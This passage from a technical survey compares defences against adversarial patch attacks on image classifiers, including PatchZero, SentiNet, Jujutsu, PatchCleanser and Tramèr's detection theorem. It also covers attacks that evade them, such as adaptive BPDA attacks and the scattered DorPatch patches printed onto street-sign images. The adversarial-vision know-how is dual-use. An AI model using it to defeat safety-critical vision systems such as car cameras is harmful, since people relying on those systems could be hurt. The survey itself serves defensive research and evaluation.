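The cut-off at 0.5 hides the detector's gradient from an attacker, so Xu and colleagues built an adaptive attack with BPDA, using a smooth S-shaped curve to approximate the cut-off.

They trained the detector in two stages. They first used an equal mixture of benign pictures and pictures with patches designed to fool only the classifier. Once the detector had begun to recognise these patches, they switched to the BPDA attack and made new patches at every training step, using the detector's current weights. Starting with the BPDA attack would have worked badly, because an untrained detector's gradients are random and patches made from them are of little use for training.

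The attacks were versions of PGD, AutoPGD (which adjusts its own step size) and CW that change only the pixels inside the patch:

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Perfect mask | PatchZero, unaware attacker | PatchZero, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.35% | 81.42% | 75.60% | 55.46% |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 9.40% | 81.34% | 76.80% | 70.02% |
| ImageNet, CW | 49.57% | 81.37% | 74.24% | Not reported |
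| RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 1.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 76.4% |

Accuracy on benign ImageNet pictures fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, a much smaller drop than with GCD or X-Ensemble. The adaptive attack with PGD, however, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 20 points. The 70.02% figure for AutoPGD is a poor guide to performance against real patches, because that attack could change each pixel value by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD attack could use the full range, as someone printing a sticker can.

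A few missed pixels can be enough for an attack to succeed. On RESISC-45, the detector found 99.8% of the patch pixels from the unaware AutoPGD attack and 98.8% of those from the adaptive one. A 9% patch contains about 5,900 pixels, so the detector missed an average of roughly 12 pixels per picture in the first case and 70 in the second. Accuracy under the adaptive attack was nearly 11 points lower than with a perfect mask. If the detector had missed entire patches in that many pictures, it would have missed far more than 1.2% of the pixels, so most of the failures probably came from small parts of patches that the detector missed.

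Xu and colleagues also show a case where the detector missed a patch whose texture resembled the background. In another test, a detector trained on AutoPGD patches gave 81.13% accuracy against new AutoPGD patches on ImageNet but 66.97% against CW patches, which look more natural. Training on CW patches raised accuracy against them to 77.41%. An adaptive CW attack on ImageNet would therefore have been an informative test, but the published results don't include one.

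The adaptive results also come from the kind of attack that the detector was trained on. When the detector is almost certain about a pixel, its probability barely responds to small changes, so an attack that works through that probability has only a very small gradient to use. An attacker could instead optimise against the detector's raw scores, or add a separate penalty for every patch pixel that the mask covers. Without such tests, 55.46% is an upper limit on PatchZero's accuracy against a fully informed attacker on ImageNet.

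### Blurring the most influential concepts

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, October 2025) describes a defence that has no detector. It uses CRAFT, a method for explaining classifiers, to break the network's internal activity for each class into a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts. CRAFT then ranks the concepts by how much the prediction varies with them. For a new image, the defence takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues hypothesise that a patch must strongly activate an important concept to change the label.

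On Imagenette, Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with PatchCleanser, a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee but has to know the largest patch size in advance:

| Pictures | No defence | PatchCleanser | Concept-based masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.8% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| 1% patch | 0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| 2% patch | 0% | 91.2% | 96.0% |
| 3% patch | 0% | 90.3% | 95.9% |

Mehrotra and colleagues claim higher accuracy without knowing the patch size. But they ran PatchCleanser with three masks instead of its usual six, which they say makes the set-ups comparable. With fewer masks, each has to be larger to cover every possible patch position and so hides more of the object, which may have lowered PatchCleanser's scores.

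The defence's performance depends partly on patch size. When it blurred only the top 2% of pixels in each map, accuracy was 61.9% with a 1% patch and 52.1% with a 3% patch. Blurring 10% raised these to 95.6% and 97.9%, but lowered accuracy on benign images to 95.6%. The defender therefore has to choose a blurring percentage that suits the patches they expect.

More importantly, Mehrotra and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence might manipulate the concept maps, and leave this to future work. Digital Watermarking also looked useful before Chiang and colleagues attacked its map, so the results in the table provide little evidence about security against an informed attacker.

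### Trials with printed patches

SentiNet and Jujutsu each used video of an ordinary object filmed with and without a printed patch beside it. In both, the patch was a published one that makes ImageNet classifiers predict "toaster".

| | SentiNet | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Banana | Mobile phone |
| Frames with the patch | 541 | About 430 |
| Frames without the patch | 610 | About 430 |
| Patch frames that fooled the classifier | 100% | 80% |
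| Attacks detected | 93.7% | 86.8% to 95.9% |
| False alarms | 9.8% | 1.2% to 5.5% |
| Right label after repair | No repair | 81.9% to 95.3% |

The ranges for Jujutsu cover four settings, from masking a quarter of the pixels in the box to masking all of them. Masking half gave the best result, with 95.3% of attacked frames labelled correctly, while masking all gave 81.9%. Masking every pixel had been best in the digital tests, so a defender who chose the setting from those tests would have got the lower figure.

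Chen and colleagues also enlarged the box for this trial, from about 20% of the picture to about 40%, because the printed patch took up more of the frame. This is reasonable when the defender knows how large the patch will appear. In a street scene, a sticker's apparent size depends on its distance from the camera, so it changes as a car approaches.

SentiNet's designers varied the patch's position and orientation, and Jujutsu's designers placed theirs at various locations around the phone. Neither group reports measured distances or viewing angles, so the trials can't show at what range the defences stop working. Each trial also covers only one object and one patch, and because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, hundreds of frames add much less evidence than hundreds of separate scenes would. Chou and colleagues propose voting over ten frames at a time, which corrected every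 remaining error in their video, but this works only if the errors are scattered through the video. Neither group printed a patch designed to evade its defence.

A similar approach has been used on robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements rather than class labels. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the arm position given by a robot's joint sensors with the position given by the model's visual features, then masks the parts of the image that cause a mismatch. This raised a real robot's successes under attack from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials, compared with 19 without an attack.

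### Spread-out and oversized patches

Masking depends on the patch being compact, but an attacker can use several patches. SentiNet caught over 99% of attacks that used two. Chen and colleagues extended Jujutsu to repeat its search until it found nothing suspicious. This version still detected about 96% of attacks with two patches and 97% with three, but the share of pictures that regained the right label fell from 77.47% with one patch to 73.11% with two and 46.98% with three. Recovery fell because masking left too little of the object to recognise. Each box covers about a fifth of the picture, so three can remove more than half of it.

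A larger patch is usually easier to detect, because it has more influence on the label. Jujutsu caught 99% of patches covering 8% to 10% of the picture. When Chen and colleagues enlarged Jujutsu's box from about 12% of the picture to about 30%, detection rose from 91.93% to 99.07%, but the share of correct labels after repair fell from 81.88% to 63.13%.

Very large patches can also defeat detection. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the picture could evade SentiNet while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time. This happens because SentiNet's control test places noise of the same size on clean pictures. Noise that large hides the objects in them and lowers the classifier's confidence, so the patch looks like an ordinary large object. A person would easily notice such a patch, but some cameras are unmonitored.

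### Patches designed around the map

The SentiNet paper tried to make patches that fooled the classifier while staying outside the Grad-CAM heat map. It tested a range of weights for the two aims, with 40 patches and 4,000 pictures for each weight. The more a patch avoided the map, the less often it changed the label, and at the best weight only 10% of attempts achieved both aims. This figure is an average over the patches, so an attacker who printed the best one might succeed more often.

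Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu with an attack that penalised large gradients inside the patch and replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve when calculating gradients. The average success rate fell from 99% against undefended classifiers to 4.9% against Jujutsu. They argue that an influential patch can't have a small gradient.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. A patch that pushes the picture deep into the wrong class can control the label even when small changes to the patch have little effect. The attacker also doesn't need a gradient of zero, only for some other region to score higher after averaging, which the penalty wasn't designed to achieve. The search was also slow, taking about 18 days for one patch on Places365 even after Chen and colleagues cut the number of noisy copies from 50 to 5. The low success rate could therefore reflect a limited search as much as a strong defence.

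In a second attack on Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues targeted the mask instead of the map by training patches to work with half of their pixels missing. When Jujutsu masked only half of the box, these patches succeeded on 48% of pictures on average. Masking the whole box cut this to 22%, still well above the result of the map-aware attack. The rate stayed higher partly because these patches were less reliable. The ImageNet patch fooled the undefended classifier on 76.8% of pictures instead of 99%, so it failed more often on the two clean pictures that Jujutsu uses for its test, and it escaped detection 23.5% of the time.

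Patches made for a single picture could exploit the same weakness more fully. An attacker who knows roughly what a camera will see, such as one particular stop sign, doesn't need a patch that works on other pictures. If the patch has no effect on other pictures, pasting it onto them reveals nothing. Chou and colleagues list such patches as an open problem for SentiNet, and Jujutsu was designed on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the exact picture. PatchZero was tested on patches made for individual pictures. Its detector doesn't depend on a patch working elsewhere, but the patch must look different from the background.

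## What can be proved about detection and masking

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A proof can rule out all attacks within a stated limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For small changes to the whole image, the main theorem is discouraging because it shows that a reliable detector would also solve much of the harder problem of classifying adversarial images correctly. For patches, however, a masking procedure provably finds the right label on most ImageNet photographs.

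### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector and classifier that together either label an image or reject it. The pair is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Rejecting x counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector could be robust by rejecting everything.

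The theorem states that if the pair is robust at distance ε on 90% of images, one can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is right on at least 90% of images under any attack of size up to ε/2. The distance can be L2, L∞ or any other metric.

The new classifier first runs the detector on the image x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier outputs the label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

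To see why this works, take an original image x with label y on which the pair is robust, and let x′ be an attacked version within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts x′, the label must be y, because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search is bound to succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other accepted image z first, but by the triangle inequality

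d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so z is also within ε of x. The detector accepts z, and the pair is robust on x, so the label of z must be y.

Imagine that images are points on a line, with a dog at 0 and a cat at 10, and that the detector accepts only points within 1 of either. The classifier and detector together are robust at distance 8, since they either answer "dog" or reject everywhere between 0 and 8. If an attacker moves the dog to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers "dog".

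The same example shows why the distance is halved. At a distance of 5, an image is as far from the cat as from the dog. The detector can still reject it, but no rectifier can determine which of the two it came from. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### The proof as a detect-then-rectify pipeline

This construction is a detect-then-rectify pipeline. It labels accepted images directly and replaces each rejected image with a nearby one before labelling it. It differs from the re-attack rectifier of Morimoto and colleagues mainly in when it stops. Re-attacking stops at the first new label, which may also be wrong, whereas the search in the proof continues until the detector accepts an image. A robust detector accepts no image of a wrong class within that distance.

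A designer with a robust detector would therefore not need a sensitivity map or a fine-tuned classifier to correct attacks half as large as those it detects. But the correction requires searching every image within ε/2 of the input, and nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time because the images that a deep network accepts form a very complicated set.

An approximate search could still be a useful test. A designer could follow the gradient of the detector's score from each rejected image until the detector accepts the result. If the starting image is within ε/2 of the original and the search moves it by no more than ε/2, an accepted image with the wrong label proves that the detector is not robust at ε.

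The theorem's converse also holds, so a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. Checking this also requires an infeasible search, and the detector rejects every benign image close to a decision boundary.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that robust detectors are about as hard to build as robust classifiers, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance. It doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible, and a fast one might exist even if the classifier built from it would be far too slow to run.

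Tramèr doubts that computing time makes much difference, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by running them for longer. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. Adversarial training can produce a CIFAR-10 classifier that resists attacks on all its training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction in the proof uses no training data beyond what the detector used, so it would avoid this shortage.

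The theorem also doesn't contradict the high AUCs that GCD and X-Ensemble reported against an unaware attacker, because catching a particular set of attacks is much easier than catching every possible attack of the same size.

### Checking published detectors

Readers can use the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If a detector is robust at ε, then a classifier with the same accuracy exists at ε/2, so readers can compare the claimed accuracy with that of the best robust classifier at ε/2.

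Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For those that reported error rates separately, he used

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − classifier's error rate on benign images

This requires error rates at a fixed threshold, not just an AUC. One surveyed detector, by Raghuram and colleagues, had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a benign error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, for adaptive L2 attacks of size up to 4. These rates imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% accuracy at size 2, where the best classifier known had 10%.

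On MNIST, the same detector was claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often submit a genuine image of another digit, which no detector should flag.

In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Tramèr attributes this mainly to most of the designers testing only fixed attacks and then treating the results as covering all attacks.

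A claim can pass the check and still be false. The claim for The Odds are Odd, the noise-based detector, passed because it implied an accuracy of at least 66% at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and the best classifier already reached 79%. Tramèr and colleagues' attack still got every image past the detector.

Results for certified defences, whose accuracy is proved, fit the theorem closely. In the survey's comparison, a certified detector has 37% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and a certified classifier has 39% at 4/255. At twice those limits, the detector has 32% accuracy and the classifier 33%.

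### Comparison with the most robust classifiers

A complete detect-then-rectify pipeline always outputs a label, so it is already a classifier. It can be compared with robust classifiers at the full attack size, without halving it.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank classifiers by their accuracy under attacks of a fixed size. Their standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. They also accept results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model. The newest entries in these tables are from 2024:

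| Test | Leader's benign accuracy | Leader's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The X-Ensemble test closest to RobustBench's is FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. X-Ensemble was right on 55% of those images, although FGSM takes only one step and the attacker did not know about the defence. The RobustBench leader has higher accuracy under a much stronger attack of the same size. A classifier published in 2019 had already reached 59.53%, so the gap isn't only due to the leader being newer.

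GCD's 77% on untargeted PGD images is higher than the leader's score, but the two are not directly comparable because the PGD attacker did not know about the defence, whereas AutoAttack has full access to the model it attacks. This difference matters a great deal, since adaptive attacks of about the same size cut the accuracy of PixelDefend and ME-Net to 15% or less.

The L2 comparison is less exact because CW, DeepFool and DDN have no fixed limit on the size of the change. But on GCD's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepFool and targeted DDN made average changes below the RobustBench limit of 0.5. GCD labelled about 75% of such images correctly against an attacker unaware of the defence, compared with 84.97% for the RobustBench leader under AutoAttack.

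GCD and X-Ensemble's ImageNet results can't be compared in this way, since they cover only 20 classes and RobustBench uses all 1,000.

Neither pipeline would qualify for the ranking. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that use randomness, have mostly zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each input, unless they come with a proof. They do so because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. GCD and X-Ensemble both use random masks, and the re-attack rectifier runs an optimisation loop.

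### Why patches need a different proof

The theorem doesn't apply to patches, because the size of a patch isn't a metric. It violates the triangle inequality, which the proof depends on. If one patch changes the top left corner of a picture and another changes the bottom right, each change is small, but no small patch covers both.

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take under any patch. These bounds widen from layer to layer and become very loose, and training takes too much computation for large networks. On CIFAR-10, the defence had a benign accuracy of only 47.8%, and a certified accuracy of 30.8% against patches covering 2.4% of the image.

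Several later methods used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. This makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy, because the network can't combine information from distant parts as freely. The best of these methods correctly classified about 55% of unattacked ImageNet images.

### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids both problems by masking the picture itself and using an ordinary classifier. It tries masks all over the picture instead of locating the patch from a gradient or a heat map, which an attacker could manipulate.

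The defender first estimates the largest patch an attacker might use, then chooses a set of masks such that any patch of that size fits completely under at least one of them. Along one side of the picture, if the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks must be at least

p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a picture of 224 by 224, six mask positions per side give s = 33 and masks of 64 by 64. The full set has 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture. Using only three positions per side would require masks of 96 by 96, which hide 18%.

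In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser outputs that label and stops.

If the first-round labels differ, PatchCleanser runs a second round on the minority masks, those that led to a label other than the most common one. It takes each minority mask in turn, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask copies get the same label, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise it tries the next minority mask. If no minority mask produces agreement, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

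This is also a form of detect-then-rectify, in which the first round detects and the second rectifies. A false alarm usually does little harm because the second round still tends to give the right label.

### An example with four masks

If a picture of a dog is eight columns wide and a patch covers two adjacent columns, four masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Mask A covers columns 1 to 3, B covers columns 3 to 5, C covers columns 5 to 7 and D covers columns 6 to 8.

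Suppose the attacker puts the patch on columns 4 and 5. Only B hides it completely, so the attacker can influence the other three labels. In the first round, A and D give "cat", B gives "dog" and C gives "fox". The majority label is "cat", and B and C are dissenters.

| First mask | With A | With B | With C | With D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | cat | dog | fox | fox | Discard |
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog | Output "dog" |

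When C is the first mask, adding B hides the patch and changes the label back to "dog", which contradicts "fox". When B is the first mask, it already hides the patch, so the attacker can't influence any of the four labels.

### Why the answer is always right

The guarantee covers any picture for which the classifier gives the right label to every two-mask version of the clean original. These versions include the same mask used twice, which is just a single mask. For such a picture, with any patch of the assumed size added, PatchCleanser can output a label at three points:

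- *All first-round labels agree.* One of the masks hides the patch, so its label is right, and the others match it.
- *All the two-mask labels for a dissenter agree.* One of the second masks hides the patch, so its label is right, and the others match it.
- *PatchCleanser falls back on the majority.* If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter. All its two-mask labels would be right and would therefore agree, so PatchCleanser would already have output the right label.

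The proof makes no assumptions about how the attacker designed the patch or what the attacker knew, so no adaptive attack technique, including BPDA and averaging over masks, can break it. Certifying a test image only requires checking all its two-mask versions, of which there are 666 for 36 masks.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The table shows results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into blocks and relates them to one another. Without a defence, the transformer's benign accuracy was 84.8%.

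| Patch, share of picture | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| About 8% | Above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | Above 80% | 20.5% |

PatchCleanser loses at most about one percentage point of benign accuracy when defending against patches that cover up to 3% of the image. GCD and X-Ensemble lose far more, but they defend against a different kind of attack. For a 2% patch, the best earlier certified defence had 54.6% benign accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy.

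Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so accuracy under a real attack may be higher. PatchZero's accuracy against an informed attacker with a 2% patch was at most 55.46%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 53.0%, only 2.46 percentage points lower, with a ResNet whose undefended accuracy was close to that of PatchZero's classifier.

The defence usually needs 36 classifier calls for a benign picture instead of one, and each dissenter adds as many as 36 more, for a maximum of 1,296. An attacker could therefore slow the system down by submitting pictures that produce many dissenters. On one graphics card, the average time per picture was 672 milliseconds. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

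Xiang and colleagues also give a version of double masking whose worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower benign accuracy. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to a network's internal features, so the early layers should not have to run again for every mask.

### Certified detection and certified recovery

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, meaning it provably gives the right label. Certified detection is weaker, guaranteeing only that the system either gives the right label or raises an alarm.

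Detection is easier to prove because it needs only the first round. Suppose the classifier is right on every one-mask version of the clean picture. After an attack, at least one mask hides the patch, so the classifier labels that version correctly. So if all the labels agree, they are right. Otherwise, the defence raises an alarm. With 36 masks, this means checking 36 images instead of 666, so more pictures pass.

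Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, works in this way, and PatchGuard++ does something similar with the network's internal features. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks, it reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. However, the certified accuracy of Minority Reports depends on how readily the defender sets it to raise an alarm. It was only about 60% at a setting that kept benign accuracy near 84%.

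An attacker can also make a detection-only defence raise an alarm every time. If a self-driving car gets an alarm instead of a label for a stop sign, that may be as harmful as a wrong label.

Some defences certify both detection and recovery. ViP, which *CertMask* (2025) cites, does this for vision transformers. A picture that fails the two-mask check may still pass the one-mask check, so a system that uses both checks could guarantee the right label on some pictures and at least an alarm on others.

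CrossCert runs two different recovery defences and compares their labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) explains that detectors based only on masking can't certify "inconsistent" images, whose masked versions get different labels even without an attack. The paper aims to extend certification to these images.

PatchCleanser remains the reference point for such work. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to multi-label classifiers, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label ones. *CertMask* looks for mask sets with theoretically optimal coverage.

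### Certificates for incoming pictures

PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on a labelled test set. It would probably protect about 62% of similar pictures in use, but users couldn't tell which ones, because the check requires both the clean picture and its true label.

A defender could instead check whether all the two-mask versions of an incoming picture get the same label. If any patch is within the assumed size, agreement is useful evidence that the label is correct. One of the masks hides the patch, so the agreed label is the one the classifier would give the clean picture with that area masked. It can be wrong only if the classifier mislabels a partly hidden clean picture.

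If no mask hides the whole patch, agreement among the predictions on masked images proves nothing. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certifying images that may already contain a patch.

### Other shapes and several patches

Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to more flexible attackers by adding more masks. They used masks for six shapes, from tall and thin to short and wide, to cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of the same area.

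For two patches, each round must try every pair of masks, and certification must check every combination of four. With 36 masks, that would require checking about 67,000 different images for each test picture. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% for one 2% patch.

Overestimating the size of a patch does less harm than underestimating it. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch area four times too large, benign accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. Even so, in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) call it unrealistic to expect a defender to know the size of a patch in advance.

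### DorPatch

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack outside PatchCleanser's assumptions. The attack changes a limited number of pixels but spreads them over the picture in many small pieces, so no single mask can hide them all.

RP2, an older attack, uses scattered stickers, but it often fails once a mask hides some of them. He et al. therefore designed DorPatch, whose patch is also spread out, to keep working when part of the picture is hidden. They optimised the position and shape of the pieces first, then their colours.

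The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with PatchCleanser set up for patches covering up to 12% of the image. LaVAN is an ordinary attack with one compact patch. The last column gives the share of attacked images that got a wrong label and still passed the two-mask agreement check.

| Attack | Pixels changed | No defence | PatchCleanser | Wrong but "certified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
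| RP2 | 3% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| LaVAN | 12% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 75.8% |

These results are consistent with the proof, which covers only patches that fit under one mask. The "certificates" in the last column also differ from PatchCleanser's, because Xiang and colleagues certify only pictures with known labels. But a system that treated agreement as proof would give its strongest assurance to wrong answers.

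DorPatch didn't require knowledge of PatchCleanser's settings. Increasing the assumed patch size from 3% to 12% raised accuracy against a 3% DorPatch only from 10.2% to 11.2%. Hiding every piece of the patch with combinations of masks would require far more classifier calls and cover more of the object.

DorPatch also works against defences that use gradients to place masks. Digital Watermarking restored accuracy to 98.7% against a 3% LaVAN patch but only to 19.6% against DorPatch, probably because DorPatch is spread widely and leaves no dense cluster of sensitive pixels to mask. DorPatch was not designed to evade this defence, so an adaptive version might reduce accuracy further.

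To test the attack physically, He and colleagues printed two ImageNet photographs of street signs, stuck them to a wall and attached printed DorPatch pieces covering 12% of each picture. They filmed the results under different lighting, at angles of up to 30 degrees and from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away. PatchCleanser correctly classified between 1.4% and 2.4% of 1,000 frames, compared with 100% without the attack. The attack still worked after printing and under moderate changes of view, but a car would have to recognise a real sign from much further away, where its camera would have more trouble resolving small pieces.
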